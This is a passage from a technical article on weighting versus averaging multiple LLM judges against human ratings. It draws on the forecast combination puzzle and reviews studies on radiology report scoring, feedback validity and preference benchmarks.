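Noise in the human ratings raises the break-even size. If half of the variance in the ratings in the running example were replaced with pure rater noise, every $R^2$ would halve, and the break-even size would rise from 72 to 188. Collecting several ratings per item reduces the noise but isn't the best use of a fixed budget of ratings. Let $s$ be the variance that the judges can't predict even in a noise-free rating, and $v$ the variance of one rater's noise. With $B$ ratings spread over $B/m$ items, $m$ to each item, the sampling variance of the weights is proportional to

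$$\frac{s + v/m}{B/m} = \frac{sm + v}{B},$$

which is smallest at $m = 1$. One rating on each of many items is therefore better for fitting weights, as long as finding more items is cheap.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula requires the gain in $R^2$, which is unknown until someone has collected ratings. The gain measured on the calibration set itself is too high, because even useless flexibility raises $R^2$ there by about $(K-1)(1-R^2)/n$. Errors in the weights then cost about the same amount on new items. So the regression's $R^2$ on the calibration set should exceed the rescaled mean's by at least

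$$\frac{2(K-1)(1-R^2)}{n}$$

before it is a better bet. With three judges, 100 ratings and an $R^2$ of 0.42, the threshold is about 0.023. Cross-validation makes the same comparison without assuming normality, though either estimate is noisy in a small sample.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists ran into this problem long before anyone used LLM judges. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each one's past errors to set its weight. The combination could have a lower squared error than either set alone. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and error covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the best weight on the first is

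$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}},$$

and the second gets $1 - w^*$. Granger and Ramanathan later recommended estimating the weights by ordinary regression with a constant, according to *Forecast combinations*. Their version is the regression combination used for judges.

Estimated weights repeatedly performed worse than people hoped. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast economic growth using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to the forecasts' recent performance. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming the forecast combination puzzle.

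*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to sampling error in the weights. If the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can only add noise. Smith and Wallis also found support for the common recommendation to ignore correlations between forecasts' errors when setting weights, which goes back to Bates and Granger, who suggested weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error. *Forecast combinations* describes later comparisons, over more series and forecasts, in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that used them.

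Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out what happens when the weight is itself a random quantity. In the simplest case, where the weight $w$ is independent of the two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the usual variance of the combination gains an extra term:

$$\operatorname{var}(w)\,\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

Using equal weights instead of the best ones also increases the mean squared error, by $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2)$. The increase from estimating the weight contains the same factor, $\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2)$, so an estimated weight that is right on average beats equal weights only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and ½. When the best weight is 0.6, for example, the standard error has to be below 0.1.

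If the weights and the forecasts are not independent, the combination can also be biased, even when each forecast is unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues note that a constant term can absorb this bias. Independence is unusual in economics because forecasters typically estimate the weights and the forecasts from the same data. It is easy to arrange with prompted judges, which leaves only the extra variance as a problem.

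Another explanation is that some studies reporting equal weights to be "just as good" may have been too small to find a difference. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They estimated the weights on half of each sample and tested on the other half whether the estimated combination beat equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the improvement less than half the time. Comparisons of two weightings of the same judges can also miss a real difference, because the two combined scores are so similar.

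Frazier and colleagues show that estimating the forecasting models and the weights together avoids the puzzle. This doesn't work for prompted judges, because they have no parameters left to fit alongside the weights.

### How much of the puzzle applies to judges

The arithmetic of estimation error applies in full, but the economists had a harder problem. Stock and Watson's data covered at most 164 quarters. With 164 independent observations, a regression on 73 forecasts would have an expected squared error 83% higher than the best weights would give, and economic data are not independent from one quarter to the next. With three judges and 164 rated items, the increase is about 2.5%.

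Economies also change, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists these structural breaks among the suspected causes of the puzzle, since weights that suited one period can fail in the next. It also lists weak forecasts, which contain so little information that the best weights are nearly equal. A random sample of the items to be scored has no structural breaks, but they can occur later, when a provider updates a judge or a different model starts writing the outputs.

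Judges may also differ in quality more than economists' forecasts do, which leaves more room for a regression to improve on the average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists equal average performance across forecasts as one of the conditions under which equal weights are optimal. It describes equal performance as a plausible default when the forecasts' performance is uncertain. That default is reasonable for a panel of leading models but poor for the ten judges in *Who Judges the Judge?*, whose Kendall's tau with human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.63 on one task.

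The puzzle is therefore a good reason to expect little from fitted weights when the judges are similarly strong, highly correlated and numerous relative to the ratings. It is a much weaker reason when one judge is far better or worse than the others, or when there are hundreds of ratings for only three judges. With the 500 ratings that Bologna and colleagues used for three judges, fitted weights would break even if they raised $R^2$ by about 0.002.

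### Using labels to correct a panel's leniency

Human labels can also be used to fit a different kind of regression, one that models the judges' biases. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

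Most of the judges approved far too much invalid feedback. They correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could approve nearly everything and still have high accuracy.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that was valid. Let $g$ be that share, $v^+$ the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts and $v^-$ the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

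$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

of the model's feedback. If a model's precision is 93% and a judge has $v^+ = 0.97$ and $v^- = 0.25$, the judge accepts 95.5%. Solving the equation for $g$ recovers 93%, but the solution is delicate. It divides by $v^+ + v^- - 1$, which is 0.22 here, so an error of one percentage point in $P$ becomes an error of 4.5 points in the estimated precision.

Jain and colleagues fitted all 42 unknowns at once (14 precisions, plus two rates for each of the 14 judges) to 196 acceptance rates, one for each pairing of a judge with a model. A penalty pulled the estimates towards the values known from human labels, with the most weight on $v^-$. They varied how many of the six labelled datasets the fit could use and measured the largest error in precision on the rest.

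| Method | Largest error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object, after repair | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled dataset | 15.8 |
| Regression, one labelled dataset | level with the best ensemble |
| Regression, five labelled datasets | 1.2 |

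The last figure overstates the advantage over the ensembles. Fitting on five datasets leaves only one for testing, so the "largest" error is the error on a single model, averaged over the six possible choices, whereas the 2.8 is the largest of six errors. If six errors are normally distributed with the same spread, the largest is on average about twice the typical one, which could account for most of the twofold improvement Jain and colleagues report. Some improvement is probably real, because they also found that with four or more labelled datasets, even the worst choice of calibration data beat the best ensemble.

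Jain and colleagues also needed labels for the ensembles, to find that four objections was the best threshold. The four-objection rule's largest error on held-out data was 4.4 points. The plain mean of the judges' estimates needs no labels or threshold, and they call it a "surprisingly strong baseline", though the four-objection rule did better.

The method estimates each judge's bias and each model's overall precision. It can get a model's precision exactly right without identifying which pieces of feedback are bad, so these results don't show how well a regression would predict ratings of individual items. The method also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every model it judges.

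Each of the six labelled datasets contained 873 to 1,230 pieces of feedback, and labelling five of them took about 200 person-hours. But just 40 to 123 pieces in each dataset were invalid, and only these can be used to measure how often a judge catches mistakes. The total number of labels can therefore be a misleading measure of a calibration set's usefulness if nearly all the items are good.

### Which items people should rate

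The calibration items should come from the same task as the items the panel will score later, with similar source material and outputs from the same sort of models. The ratings should come from the people whose opinions matter. The judges should have the same prompts and versions during calibration as they will later. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, omitting the list of valid scores from a prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point.

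Random sampling is the safe choice, but some items are more informative than others. If judges A and B give an item the same standardised score, we can't tell from its human rating which judge deserves more weight. Jain and colleagues suggest concentrating human effort on outputs where the judges disagree. For a linear regression, choosing items by the judges' scores doesn't bias the weights as long as the true relationship is linear, but choosing them by their human ratings does. The means and standard deviations used for standardising should still come from an unselected sample, which needn't have human ratings, and the test set should be random.

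Ratings of related items provide less information than the same number of ratings of unrelated items. Suppose people rate five summaries of each of 100 articles. If both the judges' scores and the regression's errors correlate at 0.5 within an article, the sampling variance of the weights is roughly $1 + 4(0.5)(0.5) = 2$ times as large as with unrelated items. The 500 ratings then provide about as much information as 250 ratings of unrelated items.

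If an edited copy of a calibration item, or another answer to the same question, falls on the test side of a split, it tests the regression on material it has already seen. A regression with four coefficients can't memorise many items, so the effect of these near-duplicates may be small. But a model that also uses features of the text can learn which topics or sources tend to get high ratings. Keeping related outputs on the same side prevents most of this. Edited copies are easy to miss, so it is best to search for them before splitting.

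### How learned weights transfer

Small changes in the judges' relative quality do little harm. In the running example, if A and B exchange validities on a new kind of item and the weights stay the same, the regression's correlation with human ratings falls from 0.649 to 0.636, the same as the mean's. A larger change does much more harm. If C's validity becomes 0.60 and the other two fall to 0.30, the old weights give a correlation of 0.454, while equal weights give 0.526.

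*Who Judges the Judge?* tested learned combinations on six tasks, each of which combined data from three or four sources. Ten judges scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. Its proposed method, LLM Jury-on-Demand, chooses a different panel for each item. For each judge, a model made of decision trees uses the text's length, complexity and topic to predict whether the judge's score will match the human one. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, weighting each score by that prediction. The table gives Kendall's tau with the reference labels over ten random splits. The best single judge was chosen by its tau on the test items, which favours it slightly.

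| Task | Mean of ten | Linear regression | Best single judge | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Summaries: groundedness | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Retrieval: completeness | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Retrieval: groundedness | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Retrieval: relevance | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

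The linear regression clearly beat the mean on one task and clearly lost to it on another. A shortage of labels probably did not cause the loss, because 60% of the data went to training and most sources had more than 1,000 items before down-sampling. The researchers created the labels for retrieval completeness artificially, by deleting sentences from reference answers and scoring the results by how much was missing. The regression also had no constant term. At least in the experiments with smaller panels, many of its predictions fell below the lowest human rating, and the researchers rounded them up to that rating, which created ties and lowered tau.

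The regression also had to use one set of weights for every source. It beat the mean in 9 of the 20 sources, lost in 7 and tied in 4. On retrieval groundedness, it led by 0.07 overall, but by 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02 within the individual sources. Part of the overall gain may therefore come from ranking items from different sources against each other, which doesn't help someone who scores only one kind of item.

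Much of the regression's lead on groundedness also came from weak judges that reduced the mean's agreement with human ratings. Removing the worst judge raised that agreement from 0.58 to 0.63, and averaging only the best three to six judges raised it to 0.65, equal to the regression on all ten. These figures may overstate the benefit of selecting judges, because the mean of the top judges reached only 0.59 in the main experiment, where the researchers chose the panel on separate validation items.

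The researchers tested transfer for Jury-on-Demand, but not for the linear regression, by leaving one source out of training and then scoring it.

| Source left out | Task | Mean of ten | Best single judge | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Retrieval: relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | Retrieval: relevance | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MS MARCO | Retrieval: relevance | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
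| DialSummEval | Summaries: groundedness | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| SummEval | Summaries: groundedness | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TL;DR | Summaries: groundedness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| UniSumEval | Summaries: groundedness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The learned combination beat the mean on six of the seven unseen sources. The exception was SummEval, but poor transfer may not be the reason, since Jury-on-Demand also did worse than the mean on SummEval (0.61 against 0.65) when its training data included that source.

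These results are encouraging for learned combinations in general, but less informative about linear regression. Jury-on-Demand's weights are always positive and add up to one, so its score can't fall outside the range of its judges' scores, even on unfamiliar material. A regression with free weights can produce scores outside that range. The German counselling study provides more direct evidence for linear weights, because its penalised regressions beat the best single judge on collections left out of the fitting. A cautious user who expects the items to vary should fit on several sources, either forbid negative weights or shrink all the weights towards equality, and check the result by leaving out one source at a time.

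### When to refit

Human ratings are tied to the items, so they remain usable when the judges change. If a provider updates a model, refitting the regression only requires having the new version score the old calibration items.

| What has changed | What to do | New human ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's version or prompt | Rescore the calibration and test items, then refit | No |
| The members of the panel | Score the items with any new judge, then refit | No |
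| The task, the source material or the models writing the outputs | Rate a sample of the new items, then refit | Yes |
| The raters or their instructions | Have the items rated again, then refit | Yes |

Public datasets are a partial exception to the first two rows. A new model may have been trained on the items and their ratings. If so, its scores will agree with human ratings better on the calibration set than on new material, and the regression will give them too much weight.

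The old weights are suspect if the judges' means, standard deviations or correlations with one another on recent items differ noticeably from those on the calibration set. Checking this requires no human ratings. But a judge's correlation with human ratings can fall while these statistics stay the same, so having people rate a few recent items from time to time is worthwhile. A small sample will reveal only large drops, because with 50 ratings a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08. Until there are enough new ratings to refit the regression, the standardised mean is the natural fallback, and a few dozen ratings are enough to correct its scale.

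## A direct comparison on radiology reports

In a study released in April 2026 and since revised, Bologna and colleagues tested averaging and linear regression on the same judges, items and human ratings. They had three judges and 500 rated examples, so errors in the fitted coefficients should raise the regression's squared error by less than 1%. The results therefore depend mainly on how much the judges differ, not on a shortage of labels.

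### The reports and their ratings

A radiology report describes what a scan shows. Each judge reads a reference report and a candidate report, but not the scan itself, and assesses how accurately the candidate conveys the reference's findings.

The pairs come from RaTE-Eval, a benchmark that Zhao, Wu and colleagues built from hospital records for *RaTEScore* (2024). They sorted reports into 49 groups by type of scan and part of the body, and took 20 reference reports from each group. They then used several automatic similarity measures to find the closest match to each reference in a separate list of 500 reports, so the candidates are real reports about other scans rather than AI-written ones. This produced 1,856 pairs, covering nine types of scan and 22 parts of the body.

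Radiologists scored each pair from 0 to 5. A 5 means most of the diagnoses are correct and any wrong descriptions are unlikely to matter clinically. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 mean about 75%, 50% and 25% of the diagnoses are correct. A 1 means the diagnosis is wrong, and a 0 means the two reports have nothing in common.

Bologna and colleagues say the test set has 444 reports, but they also say that 1,486 of the 1,856 pairs are training data, which leaves 370. The 444 may have been taken by mistake from their other dataset, RadEval, which has three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays.

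### GREEN and VERT

The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, and each used two prompts. The first comes from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*. They wanted a metric that explains its scores, unlike RadCliQ, an earlier composite that merges several automatic measures into one number. The GREEN prompt asks for the findings that match the reference and for counts of six types of error:

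- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The judge also separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. A fixed formula then gives the score:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}},$$

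or zero if nothing matches. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small model to do this, while Bologna and colleagues gave the prompt to general-purpose models.

VERT, Bologna and colleagues' own prompt, is the GREEN prompt with an added request for an overall accuracy score between 0.00 and 1.00. This lets the judge choose how heavily to weight each error.

Bologna and colleagues also used the total number of errors as a score. A candidate with nine matched findings and one significant error gets a GREEN score of 0.90, and one with a single matched finding and one significant error gets 0.50, but both have an error count of 1. Error counts predicted the radiologists' scores poorly, as expected, because the radiologists' scale is based on the share of diagnoses that are correct. GPT-4.1 mini's error counts had a Kendall's tau of 0.197 with those scores, compared with 0.420 for its GREEN scores.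 On RadEval, where the experts counted errors instead of giving an overall score, the error counts had a tau of 0.561 and the GREEN scores 0.332. Choosing an output that matches what the experts rated affected agreement much more than any method of combining judges.

### Results

Bologna and colleagues compared the plain mean of the three judges' outputs with a linear regression fitted on pairs from the training set. The table shows Kendall's tau with the radiologists' scores on the test set.

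| Output | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.449 | 0.421 | 0.452 |
| GREEN error counts | 0.222 | 0.186 | 0.241 | 0.256 | 0.265 |
| VERT score | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.489 |

Opus was the best single judge for every output. The regression beat it each time, though by only 0.003 on GREEN scores, where the mean did clearly worse than Opus. Because tau does not depend on scale, all of the regression's advantage comes from ranking the reports better.

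Two more regressions used all of the judges' outputs for a prompt (matched findings, error counts and scores). They reached 0.486 with GREEN and 0.509 with VERT.

### Where the 9.9% comes from

The study's largest reported gain, 9.9%, is the difference between the VERT regression on all outputs and Opus's VERT score alone, so it includes the effects of both the extra inputs and the weighting.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Gain over the previous row |
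|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 0.463 | |
| Mean of three VERT scores | 0.480 | 0.017 |
| Regression on three VERT scores | 0.489 | 0.009 |
| Regression on all VERT outputs | 0.509 | 0.020 |

Fitting weights to the three scores accounts for about a fifth of the total gain, and adding inputs accounts for more than two fifths. With GREEN, almost all of the improvement over Opus comes from the added inputs, which contribute 0.034 of the 0.037. (The regression on error counts also improved on Opus by about 10%, but that was only 0.024, because Opus's counts agreed so poorly with the radiologists to begin with.)

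The extra inputs probably help because GREEN's formula ignores insignificant errors and treats all significant errors alike, whereas a regression can weight each kind of output by how much the radiologists cared about it. However, Bologna and colleagues didn't fit a regression to the full set of outputs from Opus alone. That would have shown how much of the gain requires three judges, and would have needed calls to only one model.

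Extra inputs also require more human ratings. The regression had nine predictors if it used only each judge's total error count, number of matched findings and score. It had 42 if it replaced the total with separate counts of significant and insignificant errors for each of the six error types. Bologna and colleagues don't say which they used. By the formula for estimation error, squared error would increase by about 2% with nine predictors and 9% with 42, given 500 ratings. With 100 ratings, the increases would be about 11% and 77%, so someone with a small calibration set should be much more selective about which inputs to include.

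### Do the results fit the algebra?

The algebra implies that averaging works best when the judges are about equally good. The three VERT judges are within 0.036 of one another, and their mean beats the best of them. With GREEN, Opus leads the next judge by 0.084, and the mean does worse than Opus alone, as we would expect from the two-judge condition. The error counts don't fit this pattern. The tau for Gemini's counts is 77% of the tau for Opus's, the same ratio as for their GREEN scores, yet the mean of the counts beats the best single judge.

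Bologna and colleagues don't report the correlation between the judges, but we can estimate it from their results. If the scores are normally distributed, a Kendall's tau of $\tau$ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$. We convert the tau of each judge and of the mean this way, then use the formula for the mean's validity to find the average correlation between judges that would produce the observed result. If every pair of judges has that same correlation, we can also calculate the regression's tau.

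| Output | Mean beats Opus if the inter-judge correlation is below | Estimated correlation | Regression, predicted | Regression, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.451 | 0.452 |
| GREEN error counts | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| VERT score | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.484 | 0.489 |

The estimates for the two scores are plausible for LLM judges and similar to the 0.83 that *M-GATE* found for its three judges. The error counts would make sense if the judges' counts were less correlated than their scores. But the estimates assume standardised scores, and Bologna and colleagues averaged the raw outputs. If Opus's counts varied more than the other judges' counts, the raw mean would have given Opus extra weight, which could also explain why the mean did well.

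The predictions for the regression are closer than one would expect from such rough assumptions. They are also a weak test, because a well-estimated regression should do at least as well as both Opus and the mean, and it had little room to do better. The estimated correlations are imprecise too. A change of 0.01 in the tau of the VERT mean would change VERT's estimated correlation by about 0.05.

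The same calculation suggests why the regression on GREEN scores barely improved on Opus. Its standardised weights would be about 0.59 for Opus, 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and −0.03 for Gemini, so it would be close to using Opus alone. If the observed gains are accurate, the regression would need about 30 human ratings to beat the mean of the GREEN scores, about 80 to beat the mean of the VERT scores, and around 250 to beat Opus's GREEN score. With fewer than 250, it would be better to use the ratings to identify Opus as the best judge and then use its score alone.

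A different panel might have made averaging look better. Bologna and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the GREEN prompt. These reached 0.432 and 0.427, much closer to Opus than the panel's other two models were. If the scores from Opus and these two models correlated at 0.8, their mean would have a tau of about 0.475, higher than the 0.452 that the regression achieved with the actual panel. The two Claude models might correlate more strongly, which would reduce the gain. For error counts, GPT-5.6 Sol alone reached 0.296, better than the regression on all three panel members. Choosing better judges could therefore have helped more than choosing better weights, although identifying better judges also requires human ratings.

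### How strong the evidence is

Bologna and colleagues used the test set to pick the best single judge, which favours that baseline. The bias is probably minor for GREEN scores, where Opus was far ahead. It could be larger for VERT, because Opus led GPT-4.1 by only 0.011.

Sampling error matters more. The study gives a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.030 for GPT-4.1's VERT score, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. Smaller differences can still be meaningful, because every method was tested on the same reports and much of the sampling error cancels out when methods are compared. A paired bootstrap would account for this, but the study doesn't report one for the ensembles. Under the normal approximation, with 370 test reports, the standard error of the difference between the mean and the regression is about 0.006 for VERT scores and 0.011 for GREEN scores. The regression's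 lead of 0.009 on VERT could therefore easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.031 on GREEN is probably too large for that.

Even these standard errors may be too small. There are 1,856 pairs but at most 980 reference reports, so many pairs share a reference and aren't independent. Zhao and colleagues split RaTE-Eval into training and test sets but don't mention keeping pairs with the same reference in the same set. Splitting such pairs would matter little for the regression, but it could inflate the test results of a large model trained on the text of the reports.

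The comparison may also favour the regression because it uses a raw mean instead of a standardised one.

The remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate because RaTE-Eval has no measure of agreement between radiologists. On a different set of chest X-ray reports, Ostmeier and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 to 0.64 between radiologists' error counts. If agreement is similar on RaTE-Eval, the best regression's 0.509 is already within the range for radiologists.

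We also don't know whether the weights would work on other datasets, because Bologna and colleagues didn't test them on RadEval. They might well not, because the results differed between the two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6's VERT scores agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4.1 mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on RaTE-Eval (0.453) but worse than both on RadEval (0.329). Error counts were the worst output on RaTE-Eval and the best on RadEval, so if a regression on all outputs fitted to RaTE-Eval gave them little weight, its weights would be wrong for RadEval. A regression on the three VERT scores should be safer, provided its weights are all positive.

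### Other uses for the labels

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, gave the strongest result in the study. Bologna and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, on the 1,486 training pairs, setting aside a tenth of them for validation. It reached a tau of 0.578 on RaTE-Eval, well above the best regression's 0.509. It scored the test set in 36 seconds on one graphics processor, while Opus took about 22 minutes through Anthropic's servers.

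Fine-tuning used almost three times as many labels as the regression, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of a given number of labels. The fine-tuned model also transferred badly to RadEval, where its tau was 0.185, about half of what GPT-4.1 mini achieved with the VERT prompt and no training (0.371). Part of the drop may reflect the change from overall scores to error counts, but that change applied to the untrained judges too.

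Adding ten randomly chosen rated examples to GPT-4.1 mini's VERT prompt worked about as well as the regression on VERT scores. The examples raised the model's tau on RaTE-Eval from 0.445 to 0.490 when they came from RadEval, and to 0.487 when they came from RaTE-Eval's training set. The regression reached 0.489, but it used three larger models and 500 ratings. The RadEval examples also improved agreement on RadEval, from 0.359 to 0.405, but the RaTE-Eval examples didn't. Bologna and colleagues didn't combine judges that had examples in their prompts, so it isn't clear whether the two gains would add up.

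Older metrics that don't use LLM judges also do surprisingly well. RaTEScore, which extracts medical terms from the two reports and compares them, had a tau of 0.462 on RaTE-Eval, almost the same as Opus with VERT. This comparison favors RaTEScore, because Zhao and colleagues tuned its settings on human-rated data and used it to help select the candidate reports. But SPICE, a general metric for image captions, reached 0.453. Bologna and colleagues compared their judges only with other LLM-based metrics. A regression could easily include RaTEScore or SPICE as another predictor, and their errors may well differ more from the judges' errors than the judges' errors differ from one another.

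## Comparisons on preferences, summaries and other tasks

On radiology reports, the regression's advantage depended on how much better one judge was than the others. Zhu and colleagues compared averaging and regression on four benchmarks with the same seven judges. Regression matched averaging on two benchmarks, improved agreement with human ratings slightly on a third, and improved it greatly on the fourth, where the judges' average barely agreed with those ratings.

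### Seven judges on four benchmarks

Six of the seven judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3, and two models made for judging, Prometheus and Selene. The seventh was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger model. On RewardBench, LLMBar and Arena100K, the judges picked the better of two answers. Arena100K consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. On SummEval, the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

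Zhu and colleagues showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders and counted the two versions as separate items. The three pairwise benchmarks therefore needed only half as many human labels as they have items. A calibration set of 300 LLMBar items contains about 150 different comparisons.

They split each dataset 30 times into four blocks for ranking the judges, fitting the weights, choosing among the fitted candidates, and testing. Related items stayed in the same block. The fitting block, called the calibration set, ranged from 20 to 800 items, while the other blocks kept a fixed size. The table shows the mean squared error on the test items when the calibration set was at its largest for each benchmark. SummEval's ratings run from 0 to 1 here.

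| | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration items | 800 | 300 | 800 | 400 |
| Best single judge, picked on validation items | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Mean, then isotonic calibration | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Vote weighted by accuracy, then isotonic | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Ridge regression, then isotonic | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |

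On LLMBar, the mean of seven judges was barely better than a constant guess of ½, which has a mean squared error of 0.25 on the pairwise benchmarks. The mean explained 2% of the variance in the labels, compared with 12% for the best single judge and 26% for the ridge regression. Many LLMBar pairs contain a plain answer that follows the instruction and a more polished one that doesn't. The smaller judges probably made the same mistakes on these pairs and outweighed the stronger judge in the mean.

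Ridge also did much better than the best judge alone, so the other judges' verdicts helped once they were suitably weighted. Zhu and colleagues don't report the weights, so it isn't clear whether any were negative.

Most of the improvement on LLMBar came from knowing how accurate each judge was. The weighted vote in the table sets each judge's weight from its accuracy on the calibration items and ignores correlations between judges. It achieved about four fifths of ridge's reduction in squared error. Weights inferred from agreement among the judges, using a version of the Dawid–Skene method, reached only 0.238, perhaps because the weak judges agreed with one another.

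On RewardBench, the judges were accurate enough that their mean score explained 91% of the variance, and ridge did no better. On Arena100K, no method in the table explained more than about 8%. Each Arena label is one visitor's vote, and people often disagree about which of two answers is better, which probably makes much of the variance unpredictable.

On SummEval, ridge regression did slightly better than the mean of the judges' scores, reducing the typical error from 0.87 points to 0.83 on the 1–5 scale. Judging from the correlations that Zhu and colleagues report, always guessing the average rating would give a mean squared error of about 0.07 in the table's units, so the share of variance explained rose from roughly 32% to 38%.

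The standard errors for these results are 0.001 to 0.003 for the combinations and up to 0.004 for the best single judge. They measure variation among 30 splits of the same data, so they understate the uncertainty about new items. The differences on LLMBar are far too large for this to matter, but it could matter for the smaller differences on RewardBench and Arena100K.

The SummEval result may also depend on who rated the summaries. Narayanan found that one judge's scores agreed well with experts' ratings of these summaries but had almost no correlation with crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, but the three experts' ratings together predicted them no better than the judge's scores did, and a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A regression fitted to the crowdworkers' ratings might therefore predict them poorly from the judges' scores.

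### The mean also used labels

Every method in the table, including the mean, uses human labels, because isotonic calibration fits a curve to them. This calibration can greatly reduce squared error. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 65% of the time. If its verdicts count as 0 or 1, its Brier score is 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting ½. If we use labels to estimate the judge's accuracy and replace its verdicts with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the Brier score falls to 0.23, although the judge still picks the same answers.

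The comparison is therefore between fitted weights and a calibrated mean. This is the right comparison for someone who already has labels and wants to know how to use them. Zhu and colleagues don't report the squared error of a mean that uses no labels.

Unequal weights can help more when the judges are weaker. Shin and Sala used 20 open models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Averaging their scores predicted 55.1% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, while VoirDire's weighted combination predicted 64.6%. On human preferences from MT-Bench, the figures were 61.3% and 62.4%. VoirDire also adjusts the judges' scores before weighting them and uses labels only to choose its settings, so the comparison doesn't test regression. But it does show that equal weights aren't always good enough for predicting Arena votes.

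### Results with fewer labels

Zhu and colleagues report the calibrated mean and ridge separately only for the largest calibration sets. For smaller sets, they report the results of using validation items to choose among six simple methods and seven panel sizes. The methods included the calibrated mean, the weighted vote, ridge and logistic regression.

On LLMBar, the chosen combination kept improving as the calibration set grew. Its squared error was 0.221 with 20 items, 0.197 with 100 and 0.183 with 300. On SummEval, the error fell from 0.051 with 32 items to 0.044 with 512, and barely changed with 800. On Arena100K, it fell only from 0.237 with 50 items to 0.232 with 400. On RewardBench, it stayed between 0.022 and 0.023 from 50 items to 800.

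SummEval has 16 summaries of each article. If the splits kept all the summaries of an article together, a calibration set of 32 covered only two articles, which may be one reason the error fell so slowly.

These totals exclude the labels used to rank judges and choose among candidates, another 200 on LLMBar and 384 on SummEval. Another experiment included every label in its totals. It fitted the weighted vote for preferences and ridge regression for summaries, both followed by isotonic calibration, to very small samples.

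| | 16 labels | 64 labels | Largest calibration set | Calibrated mean, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, weighted vote | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| LLMBar, weighted vote | 0.260 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| Arena100K, weighted vote | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.231 |
| SummEval, ridge | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.047 |

With 16 labels, the weighted vote did worse on LLMBar and Arena100K than always guessing ½, and ridge on SummEval was hardly better than guessing the average rating. With 64 labels, the weighted vote on LLMBar easily beat a mean calibrated on 300 items. On the other benchmarks, 64 labels weren't enough to match the mean in the last column, but that mean used hundreds of labels and would have done worse with 64.

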